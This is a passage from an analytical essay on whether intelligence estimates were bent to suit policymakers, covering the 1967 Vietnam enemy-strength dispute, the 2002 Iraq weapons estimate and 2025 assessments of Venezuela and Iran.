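| Regular forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | at least 35,000–40,000 |
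| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Military total | 221,000–281,000 | 213,000 | 224,000–249,000 | at least 223,000–248,000 |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Militia and similar groups | 120,000 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Sum of the above | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 | no sum given |

The CIA used these figures to argue that Carver had not simply accepted the military's numbers, which is partly right. MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and service troops, and the agreed military total was within the range of the Washington draft. But leaving out the militia cut the overall total by well over 100,000, which had been MACV's main aim.

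Adams called the negotiation "rug bazaar bargaining", and Carver's record of the offers supports that description. MACV started at 85,000 political cadre, then proposed 70,000 to 80,000. The visitors asked for 80,000 to 90,000, and the two sides settled exactly halfway between those ranges. Evidence about the Viet Cong is unlikely to have led analysts to the midpoint of two offers.

Several participants, including Adams and Komer, believed Helms had ordered Carver to give in, and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers described a cable of 11 September. In its 1975 paper, the CIA flatly denied that any such cable existed. Carver recalled proposing the deal himself, and on 13 September he cabled Helms that he had worked out a compromise, subject to Helms's approval. Helms said in 1992 that he remembered no order, but that Carver already knew he wanted an agreed figure and that "it didn't mean a damn"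 which one.

Helms's attitude probably mattered more than any cable. He had sent Carver to get an agreement from people who were under orders not to change their position, so an agreement was possible only if Carver gave way. Carver's own team was also divided. One member thought the exact numbers unimportant, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's man took a position halfway between the two sides. Helms had other reasons to avoid a fight, since he was already defending the CIA's view that bombing North Vietnam was doing little to hamper the enemy, and he needed the military's cooperation on other questions.

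### What the analysts published

The finished estimate, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), appeared on 13 November. Its opening conclusions gave 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, and said that Communist military and political strength had declined over the past year. The estimate gave the military total of "at least 223,000-248,000", and the warning that the whole Communist organisation was "considerably greater", only well into the body.

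Other passages in the body are also hard to reconcile with the conclusions. The drafters admitted that they had previously underestimated every element except the regular forces, and that the new figures reflected better information rather than enemy growth. They wrote that their evidence was too weak for a confident estimate of the militia, but mentioned documents suggesting it numbered about 150,000 in early 1966. They also excluded the militia from the military total while conceding that some of the enemy's recorded losses were militia. Anyone who subtracted all the losses from this smaller total would therefore have overestimated how fast the enemy was running out of men.

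Ford calls the result a rout for the CIA and puts the published total at 208,000 at most, far below the Saigon agreement. He seems to have added only the two numbers in the conclusions, which leaves out the service troops. The estimate's own military total is within 1,000 of the September figures, so the CIA had already made most of its concessions in Saigon. Ford also reports a fall of nearly 100,000 from the previous year's estimate, which he puts at 285,000 to 305,000. The conclusions of that estimate, *NIE 14.3 66*, give 260,000 to 280,000. The drop on paper was therefore nearer 35,000, and even that compares totals that cover different categories.

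In a memo written four days before publication, Adams wrote that the text "encourages self delusion" and traced how the estimate of administrative service troops had changed. The first draft put them at 75,000 to 100,000. Later drafts lowered this to 50,000 to 75,000, then to 40,000 to 60,000, and then to "at least 35,000 to 40,000", with a note that the true number could be considerably higher. Finally the drafters deleted the note. Adams conceded that the words "at least" kept the sentence technically accurate, but he thought the evidence could support about twice the printed figure. MACV's own draft study that September had counted about 100,000 self-defence militia and 20,000 in the secret branch, so he saw no analytical reason to leave them out.

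MACV then told the press that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. A CIA official had objected to a draft of this briefing because it implied that the United States had overestimated the guerrillas, when the analysts had just concluded that it had underestimated them. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing and that its strength was steadily declining.

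### Orders, and officers who carried them out

Carver inferred an order from the way MACV's officers behaved, and Hawkins, who had to work within the limit, confirmed it to Allen. Other evidence came out years later in a libel case. Edwin Moïse, a historian who has catalogued the records of the case, lists an analyst of enemy supply units whose superiors ordered him to lower his estimates around the time of the Saigon conference. He also lists an Army officer who had to look for evidence that setbacks were forcing the Viet Cong in one region back to guerrilla warfare. The officer reported that the evidence did not show this, and his superiors transferred him. These are sworn statements by people on one side of a lawsuit, but they agree with what Hawkins said privately in 1967, long before the suit.

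Orders from above only partly explain what individual officers did. Hawkins kept producing an official count that he thought was about 200,000 too low, though he told a colleague at another agency what he believed. Colonel Daniel Graham, who headed MACV's estimates staff, argued hard in Saigon that the irregulars had no military significance. Years later, according to Allen, Graham said that "of course" he had not believed the 300,000 figure and had defended it because it was the command's position. The evidence for this admission is Allen's word, and Allen had opposed Graham. If Allen reported it correctly, Graham shared the visitors' doubts, but they could not have known it from his confident arguments.

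Both men knew what their superiors wanted, so they were obeying rather than anticipating. Some officers at the CIA's own Saigon station came closer to anticipation. Ford writes that they had tended to defend MACV's ceiling because they worried that a much higher total would be politically embarrassing.

### The case for leaving the militia out

The militia were difficult to count and classify. The estimate describes people of all ages, many of them women, who were mostly unarmed, partly trained and part-time. They never left their home areas. A commander can learn little about the attacks he may face from a total that adds village lookouts to North Vietnamese infantrymen.

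The two sides also used different methods. The CIA explained in 1975 that analysts add a unit to an order of battle only after strict proof, such as a prisoner or several documents from its headquarters, so the count lags behind events. In an estimate, analysts use judgement to fill the known gaps, and the total is usually higher. Adams's colleagues thought his work needed more research before it could overturn MACV's figures. R. Jack Smith, who headed CIA analysis in 1967, called the evidence for the higher total "spongy" and thought insisting on that total would have been intellectually dishonest.

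The political scientist James Wirtz went further in a 1991 article and a book on the Tet Offensive, the Communist attacks of early 1968. As Moïse summarises the article, Wirtz argued that the dispute arose because the organisations defined an enemy combatant differently, and that Tet suggested MACV's estimates of combat forces had been too high. Carver similarly defended his bargain by pointing out that the enemy could not follow up the offensive. Moïse calls Wirtz's first claim a misunderstanding and his second preposterous.

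Definitions mattered, but they don't explain the timing. An undated intelligence paper, *Enemy Strengths and Logistical Requirements in SVN*, shows that MACV's total once included 100,000 to 120,000 irregulars and 40,000 political cadre. In *Interview I*, an oral history, Adams (1984) recalled that nobody disputed which categories to count until about June 1967, when Davidson took over as intelligence chief. MACV therefore began to argue that the militia did not belong in the count shortly after its own analysts had found many more of them.

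Adams also had a military reason for including the militia. He said that mines and booby traps caused about a third of American casualties in Vietnam, compared with about 3% in the Second World War, and that the militia probably laid most of these devices. If he was right, that would justify counting the militia and reporting them separately, as the August draft had done, but it would not show that his figure of 600,000 was correct. Nobody has established the true number.

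### What Tet, the inquiries and the trial established

On 30 January 1968 Communist forces attacked across South Vietnam on a scale that stunned Washington. The low count had helped create the expectation that the enemy could not do this, but the surprise had other causes too. On 8 December 1967 the CIA's Saigon station had reported that the war was probably nearing a turning point. The CIA's *Review of the Situation in Vietnam*, written by analysts at headquarters and dated the same day, said that "no early turning point appears likely". Carver sent the station's paper to the White House with a note that it was not the agency's considered view. The headquarters analysts had misjudged the enemy's intentions, and a better count of enemy forces might not have helped them.

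After the attacks, MACV's figures became difficult to reconcile. Adams liked to retell an exchange from March 1968, which he took from a book by Herbert Schandler. A general told Johnson's outside advisers that US and allied forces had killed 80,000 of an enemy force of 240,000. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, assumed three seriously wounded for every man killed, which made 320,000 casualties in all, and asked who was left to fight. The strength, the losses and the assumed ratio could not all be right, but his sum does not show which was wrong, and some of the dead may have been militia whom MACV had stopped counting.

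The CIA reopened the dispute in February and returned to its higher figures at a conference in April. A White House memo from March, which Moïse lists, is more telling because it concerns regular troops, whom everyone had always counted. According to the memo, the CIA by then estimated enemy combat forces in November 1967 at 142,000, while the agencies had agreed on 118,000. If the CIA's later estimate was right, the published figure was about a sixth too low even in the category that analysts trusted most, and the argument about militia cannot explain that.

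Adams filed a formal complaint about the CIA's conduct in May 1968. The agency's inspector general and a review board of senior officials both rejected it. The board was not very independent, because Helms appointed it, his deputy chaired it, and Helms's own role was part of the complaint. The CIA's one good defence was that it had told senior officials several times in 1966 and 1967 that the true total was probably much higher than MACV's, and in December 1967 it repeated that the agreed numbers were too low.

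Adams left the CIA in 1973 and published his charges in *Harper's* two years later. In 1982 CBS broadcast them in a documentary, *The Uncounted Enemy*, and Westmoreland sued the network, Adams and several CBS employees for libel. At the trial Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, who had been Westmoreland's intelligence chief until mid-1967, testified that the 300,000 limit had been set for political reasons. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict. By then the lawyers had made public a huge quantity of documents and sworn testimony.

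Moïse, who has written a book on Tet and says he can hardly claim to be unbiased, thinks this evidence proves that officers deliberately distorted the estimates. He agrees that CBS broke normal journalistic rules by giving little airtime to witnesses who denied the distortion, but he finds that the people it featured most described events accurately. He faults the programme for casting doubt on the American military victory at Tet and for assuming that the White House did not know what MACV had left out. Johnson seems to have known a good deal of it. Rostow had warned him about the higher figures, and the day after the estimate came out, Helms told Johnson he had considered not publishing it.

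## Were the estimates of Iraq's weapons bent before the 2003 war?

In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies gave Congress a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It was wrong about nearly all of them, or "dead wrong" in the words of the presidential WMD Commission (2005), chaired by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. In the Vietnam dispute, cables and testimony recorded a ceiling on the numbers and named people who enforced it. Investigators have found nothing like that for Iraq, and the two main American inquiries reported no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements on weapons. Critics think the inquiries looked for orders, but the pressure had worked in other ways.

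### An estimate in three weeks

Four Democratic senators, not the White House, asked for the estimate. They wrote between 9 and 17 September 2002, during the debate over going to war, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. The agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. Pillar describes the request as a way to add the agencies' endorsement to the case for war. Some members of Congress used the estimate to justify voting for the war, but three of the four senators who requested it (Richard Durbin, Bob Graham and Carl Levin) voted against.

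The drafters knew what the administration believed. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out that Vice President Dick Cheney had already said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones.

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) normally takes months. The drafters finished the one on Iraq's weapons in three weeks, partly by pasting together passages from earlier papers. One analyst at the Department of Energy told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". Another analyst, at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), agreed with an Air Force dissent about Iraqi drones but never joined it. He blamed the speed of the process.

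The haste also affected the wording. The CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002) states flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". This was the summary at the front of the estimate and the only part many people read. Two CIA analysts later said they would have preferred "we judge" or "we assess". The committee concluded that more time might have removed minor inaccuracies but none of the fundamental flaws. Most of the analysts agreed that their main conclusions would have been the same.

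Those conclusions went well beyond what the agencies had written less than two years earlier. The last column of this table gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the invasion.

| | December 2000 | October 2002 NIE | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No major steps to rebuild the programme | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding it and will probably have a weapon this decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
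| Biological | One source suggests production, which the agencies cannot confirm | Iraq has weapons, mobile factories and a larger programme than before 1991 | Stocks destroyed in 1991–92, no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Up to 100 tons | At least 100 tons and possibly 500, with production under way | No substantial stocks or credible signs of new production |

The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons had an especially weak basis. Rovner traces the increase mostly to suspicious activity around chemical plants, including images of what looked like decontamination trucks. An INR analyst objected that ordinary munitions also need a fire-safety truck. Rovner traces the upper limit of 500 tons to the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War.

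The drafters printed three dissents. INR saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy thought it was, but disputed the main evidence. The Air Force's intelligence chief doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

### The aluminium tubes

That main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, which the agencies learned about in the spring of 2001. CIA analysts decided that Iraq wanted the tubes for the rotors of gas centrifuges. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a rotor, which separates the lighter atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. Energy Department experts thought Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets.

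The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq treats the purpose of the tubes as a technical question that analysts could have answered at the time. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department circulated the measurements in August 2001. A year later the Army's experts on conventional weapons called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes, although their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. The CIA took the Army's opinion as support for its own. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

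The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. One of Iraq's own prototypes from before 1991 could enrich four to five times as much uranium per machine. With the new tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year, and the Energy Department thought it highly unlikely that any country would choose such a route. The key judgments included the same calculation, stating that all agencies agreed about 25,000 such centrifuges could produce enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year. This was accurate, but it sounded threatening without the Energy Department's doubts.

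Analysts found support for their theory in almost anything. They thought the "high" price of up to $17.50 a tube showed how much the purchase mattered to Iraq, though an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

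After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found that the tubes were most likely for rockets. American analysts had taken the precise manufacturing Iraq demanded as a sign of a bomb programme, but the group concluded that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared their chief and wanted to look effective.

The CIA concluded in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, before the attacks of 11 September and before President Bush publicly committed to removing Saddam Hussein. Pressure for war therefore cannot explain the origin of this view, but it may have affected how firmly the CIA held it. According to Rovner, the agency presented the view to senior officials with more confidence in August 2002 than it had before, though it had gathered no new evidence.

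The Energy Department's position is harder to explain without politics. It had rejected the tubes as evidence, but it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other purchases and a report about African uranium that no other agency relied on much. A former senior intelligence officer told the WMD Commission that this "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's own analyst at the drafting meetings denied any political pressure, direct or indirect, but then conceded that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting." His remark comes close to describing bottom-up anticipation, although the report that quotes it found no evidence of political pressure. The department's position also left INR alone in dissenting from the most important judgement in the estimate.

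### Curveball

Almost all the evidence that Iraq had mobile germ factories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He talked to German intelligence, which refused to let the Americans question him and passed summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports based on what he said. It did not try to check whether he was telling the truth, because it considered that the analysts' job.

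There were many warnings about Curveball. The only American who met him before the war, in May 2000, found that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories he described were supposed to use. CIA analysts discounted this evidence and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true.

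In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm Curveball's claims, but their language grew more certain. By October 2001 the CIA judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents, and in September 2002 its director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. Three other sources seemed to support Curveball. The DIA had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, so the NIE's drafters used it.

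Analysts' growing reliance on Curveball is the best evidence that political pressure doesn't explain the whole failure. The largest change in wording came before October 2001, and Rovner himself finds no attempt to manipulate estimates before the summer of 2002. Curveball gave analysts convincing technical detail about something they already half believed.

The political climate mattered more just before the war. On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, the American who had met Curveball repeated his doubts in an email. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that the people in charge probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. Nobody had told the deputy chief to suppress the warning, but he had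 guessed what his superiors wanted. Powell never heard about the doubts. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. Cheney asked for more information. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger, where a former prime minister said he knew of no such contract. The former prime minister also recalled a 1999 meeting with an Iraqi delegation that he thought wanted to discuss uranium sales, but he had let the subject drop. Both sides of the argument could therefore cite the trip. INR told other agencies in March 2002 that a sale was unlikely.

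The NIE said that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". The drafters added that they could not confirm whether it had succeeded, and they left the claim out of the key judgments. INR called the claim "highly dubious" in an annex. A CIA nuclear analyst later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he wished they had qualified the sentence, and he partly blamed the rush. The same page of the NIE says Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which international inspectors checked once a year.

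The documents behind the story reached the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, a few days after the NIE came out. INR soon warned that they might be forgeries, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for several months and kept repeating the claim to officials who asked. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, the president said that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it finally received them. One of them referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but July 7 was a Friday that year.

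The WMD Commission attributes this to carelessness, and most of it probably was. But the analysts had spent months treating Iraq's denials as proof of deception, and they did not examine these documents, which supported their theory, until after the president had used the claim.

### The public version

On 4 October, three days after Congress received the classified estimate, the agencies released a public white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The white paper omits "We judge that", so the judgement reads like a fact. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words and passages that appear only in the classified version.

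The dissents fared worse. According to Rovner, the public paper said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for nuclear use, while "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the doubters included two agencies, one of which was the government's main source of nuclear expertise.

Graham and Levin noticed that the paper also left out a judgement that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless it attacked him first. Tenet agreed to release that passage, and newspapers reported a split between the agencies and the president. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, then urged Tenet to "clarify the issue". Tenet told a reporter there was no inconsistency, and later regretted appearing partisan. In December the president complained that a briefing on the evidence would not convince the public, and Tenet promised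 a better one.

Rovner counts these two episodes as direct politicization. Both came after the NIE was finished, so they cannot have shaped it. They show that the White House was willing to pressure the CIA's director over how intelligence was presented, which makes earlier pressure more plausible. But Rovner's case that officials skewed the estimate itself depends on subtler influences.

### What the inquiries asked

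The Senate committee first reviewed how the agencies had reached their judgements and put off the question of how politicians had used them. In July 2004 all its members agreed that most of the key judgements were overstated or unsupported, and blamed groupthink. The members split by party over whether analysts had been pressured. Republicans said no analyst had reported any pressure, while Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. In PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the committee's senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, argued that the majority had defined pressure too narrowly. The CIA's ombudsman for complaints of politicization had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in his 32 years at the agency.

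The Senate Intelligence Committee published its main findings on politicians' statements in June 2008, after Democrats had taken control of it. It found that officials' claims about weapons had generally matched the estimates but concealed the disagreements in them. It also found that the intelligence did not support officials' suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

President Bush created the Silberman-Robb commission, also known as the WMD Commission, but did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers had used intelligence. The commission interviewed hundreds of current and former officials and reported that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never caused them to alter a judgement. However, it also acknowledged in its overview that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism about the conventional wisdom. Rovner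 and Pillar would call that environment a form of pressure.

In Britain, intelligence chiefs and policy officials both sit on the Joint Intelligence Committee, and Rovner notes that its assessments contain no dissents. On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier that the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, had overseen. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order, but did not explain that the analysts thought this referred to battlefield munitions.

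Five days before publication, Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, had emailed Scarlett about the draft's claim that Saddam would use these weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Powell worried that readers would conclude that only an invasion would create the danger, and the drafters removed the condition.

Two British inquiries examined the dossier. The government set up Lord Butler's review in February 2004 to assess the accuracy of the intelligence and compare it with the government's statements and investigators' later findings. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he thought the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the evidence. He considered it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make clear how thin the sources were. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry covered Britain's involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009. It reported in 2016 that the government had presented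 the threat with unjustified certainty, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence did not put his claims beyond doubt.

Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. Given Powell's email, that finding depends heavily on what counts as improper. Scarlett had agreed to a political aide's request, but he remained in charge of the text and could give professional reasons for the change. Chilcot also found that neither the intelligence committee nor policy officials had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons, an omission that a search for improper instructions would not detect.

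### Would the inquiries have noticed?

Pillar was the senior US analyst for the Middle East at the time. He helped write the white paper, which he later said he regretted. He knew the process from the inside, but he also has a reason to blame the politicians. He thinks that knowing what the administration wanted almost certainly helped stop analysts from asking why Saddam might behave suspiciously if he had no weapons. He argues that even analysts who notice this kind of influence are reluctant to report it, because that sounds like admitting they lack integrity.

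If he is right, asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a poor test, because those who had shaded their judgements without realising it would say no, just as those who had resisted would. The unanimous denials are good evidence only that nobody received a crude order.

Rovner looks instead at how the agencies' behaviour changed. From June 2002 Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, regularly visited CIA headquarters. One official said the visits had a "chill factor", though the Senate committee found nothing inappropriate about them. Rovner also notes that the DIA wrote differently for different readers. In one classified paper, the DIA said there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing chemical weapons, and it was similarly careful in another that policymakers were unlikely to see. The estimates that went to policymakers that year were much firmer. Analysts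 with the same evidence should reach the same conclusions whoever will read them. The comparison is imperfect, since an NIE combines the views of many agencies, but it is the best evidence that analysts shaded their judgement on chemical weapons.

Political pressure may also have discouraged the agencies from reconsidering their judgments. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency soon concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA did not change its position before the war. In Rovner's account, intelligence managers had resigned themselves to war by then and saw no point in reopening the question. As late as March 2005, the CIA had not published a new assessment of the tubes, though its analysts had come to accept that Iraq had probably wanted them for rockets. Some of that delay must have come from ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake.

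The main reply came from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that analysts believed Iraq had weapons because this was the most plausible reading of its behaviour. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme until 1991 and had spent years obstructing inspectors. Analysts had held much the same view under President Clinton, and the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war held it too.

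The foreign services' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were not working independently. Curveball's reports came from Germany, and at least one other country received them too. The British were more cautious than the CIA about the tubes, where analysts had to judge physical evidence. But foreign services also shared the general belief that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological weapons. That belief predated Curveball's reports, and even INR accepted it.

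Jervis agreed that the political atmosphere probably encouraged excessive certainty, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Analysts writing an honest estimate in 2002 would probably still have concluded that Iraq had some chemical and biological weapons. They would also have admitted that there was hardly any direct evidence of current production and that the nuclear case depended on a disputed purchase. Pressure is a poor explanation for the mistaken belief, but it could partly explain why the actual estimate said that Iraq had these weapons rather than that it probably had them.

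The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) reached a similar verdict, that the change between the earlier assessments and the NIE "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Rovner's test for cases without a paper trail also suggests it, because several people complained, the agencies broke with their normal methods, and the public version left out both doubt and dissent. The classified estimate meets the last criterion less clearly, since it printed the dissents, and the most obvious break with normal methods was the three-week deadline, which followed from a request by senators who mostly opposed the war.

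### The alleged link with al-Qaeda

Officials also wanted evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and by most accounts they pushed harder for this than for anything about weapons. The CIA told the president on 21 September 2001 that the two were rivals, but policymakers kept asking. One participant told Tenet about a meeting at which Libby questioned analysts like a lawyer, asking whether they would change their judgement if a particular report were true, then repeating the question for other reports. After about six such questions, the participant told Libby that the evidence as a whole "just does not take us as far as you believe".

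The CIA did yield somewhat. In June 2002 its counterterrorism analysts wrote a paper called *Iraq and al-Qa'ida: Interpreting a Murky Relationship*, which they described as "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections". The agency's Middle East analysts complained that it was one-sided. The approach was defensible because missing a real alliance could have been disastrous, and the counterterrorism analysts acknowledged critical gaps in what the agency knew. Rovner thinks the CIA said less about those gaps after August, but it still did not conclude that Iraq and al-Qaida were allied. The Senate committee later judged that the agencies had been right to report several contacts but no "established formal relationship", according to NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*.

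Some officials went round the analysts instead. Soon after the attacks of 11 September, the Pentagon's policy office under Douglas Feith set up a small team to search old intelligence for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The name Office of Special Plans was later used for this team and for all the policy office's other pre-war intelligence work. The team drew on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown, and it gave some of its reports to the press. Rovner thinks this work was at first a substitute for politicization, since officials who could produce their own analysis did not need to change the CIA's. In August 2002 the team briefed the CIA and criticised it for failing to connect the evidence. Christina Shelton, one of the briefers, later said that she had simply summarised reports that came mostly from the CIA. Even if they did, selecting only reports that support one conclusion is cherry-picking.

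The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work was legal but inappropriate, because it did not clearly show senior officials where it differed from the intelligence agencies' consensus. Jessica Mathews, the Carnegie Endowment's president, had already cited the separate Pentagon cell as evidence of pressure, along with top officials' demands for raw intelligence.

Jervis took the al-Qaeda case as evidence that pressure had not caused the error about weapons. If pressure had been strong enough to do that, he reasoned, analysts should also have reported an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The case shows that pressure alone could not make analysts reach a conclusion they thought was false, but it could still have made them more certain of one they already favoured. As an invented example, suppose that a government's preference doubles the odds analysts give to the answer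 it wants. If they start at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, they move to 8 to 1, or 89%, and may drop the word "probably". If they start at 10%, or 1 to 9, they move to 2 to 9, or 18%, and still judge it unlikely.

Supporters of the war were accusing analysts of pursuing their own policy, and Pillar says the fight over al-Qaeda left the analysts less willing to raise doubts about the weapons, where nearly everyone already agreed with the administration. If he is right, their resistance on al-Qaeda partly explains why they challenged so little of the case on weapons.

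## What happens when analysts do not bend?

CIA analysts never reported an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although officials repeatedly asked about one. Since 2025, other American analysts have stood by unwelcome judgements about Venezuela and Iran, and much of what they wrote became public within weeks. The second Trump administration punished some of them and ignored others.

### The Venezuelan gang

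In January 2025, Curlee passed on the White House's question about Tren de Aragua. The administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act to deport suspected gang members. The National Intelligence Council answered on 26 February that Venezuela's government and the gang were adversaries. According to Savage and Barnes in *Spy Agencies Do Not Think Venezuela Directs Gang, Declassified Memo Shows*, some corrupt officials had ties to gang members, but the gang was too disorganised to carry out instructions.

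On 15 March President Trump nevertheless proclaimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's regime. The New York Times reported the contradiction five days later. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sent the article to Michael Collins, the Council's acting chair, and told him to "rethink" the assessment.

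Savage, Barnes and Haberman learned the emails' contents from people briefed on them. Kent conceded that Venezuela might not be directing the gang, but argued that flooding the United States with migrants was still a hostile act. He wanted a new assessment that reflected "basic common sense" by the end of the week. On 3 April he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

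In *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Emily Harding gives an innocent reading of the request and a political one. On the innocent reading, Kent wanted an update, as policymakers often do, because a month had passed and officials had interviewed more detained migrants. The FBI also took a darker view of Venezuela than the other agencies, and had warned in a January memo that the regime was enabling the gang's expansion, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S.* But the FBI based its dissent on reporting "as of February 2024", a year before the first assessment, so this was hardly new evidence. Kent also mentioned whom the answer might embarrass, which he had no need to do if he only wanted an update.

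The Council finished its second memo on 7 April and kept its main judgement, that Maduro's regime was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. Venezuelan forces had arrested and killed gang members, and spy agencies had found none of the messages or payments they would expect if the government were giving orders. The FBI's evidence came from detainees, who might lie to win lighter punishment. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) also included evidence on the other side. It reported that low-level military and political leaders had possibly helped the gang's chiefs escape from a prison in 2023, and that Chilean officials suspected Venezuela's government of ordering a murder in Chile.

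Collins did accept several of Kent's edits, and Kent was pleased enough with the memo to order its declassification. The key sentence opens with the concession that Venezuela's "permissive environment" lets the gang operate. That is close to the point Kent wanted to lead with, though accounts of the emails do not show who added it. ODNI released the memo on 5 May, and Gabbard still removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, on 13 May.

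Gabbard's office said the two intelligence officials she fired had opposed Trump but gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*). Officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins, one of the two, had deliberately undermined the president's agenda (Colorado Politics, 2025, *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*). Gabbard moved the National Intelligence Council from the CIA's buildings into her own.

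Kent intervened only after the newspaper report, and Gabbard dismissed the two officials eight days after the memo's release. Trump had contradicted the first assessment while it was still secret, and apparently no one at the Council suffered for it. Publicity seems to have provoked the reaction more than the assessment's conclusion did, as Rovner's oversell model predicts.

### Iran's nuclear programme in 2025

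In March 2025 the agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Gabbard presented their judgement. Asked about it in June, Trump replied, "I don't care what she said." Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" and complained that people had taken the judgement out of context (Tompkins, *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*).

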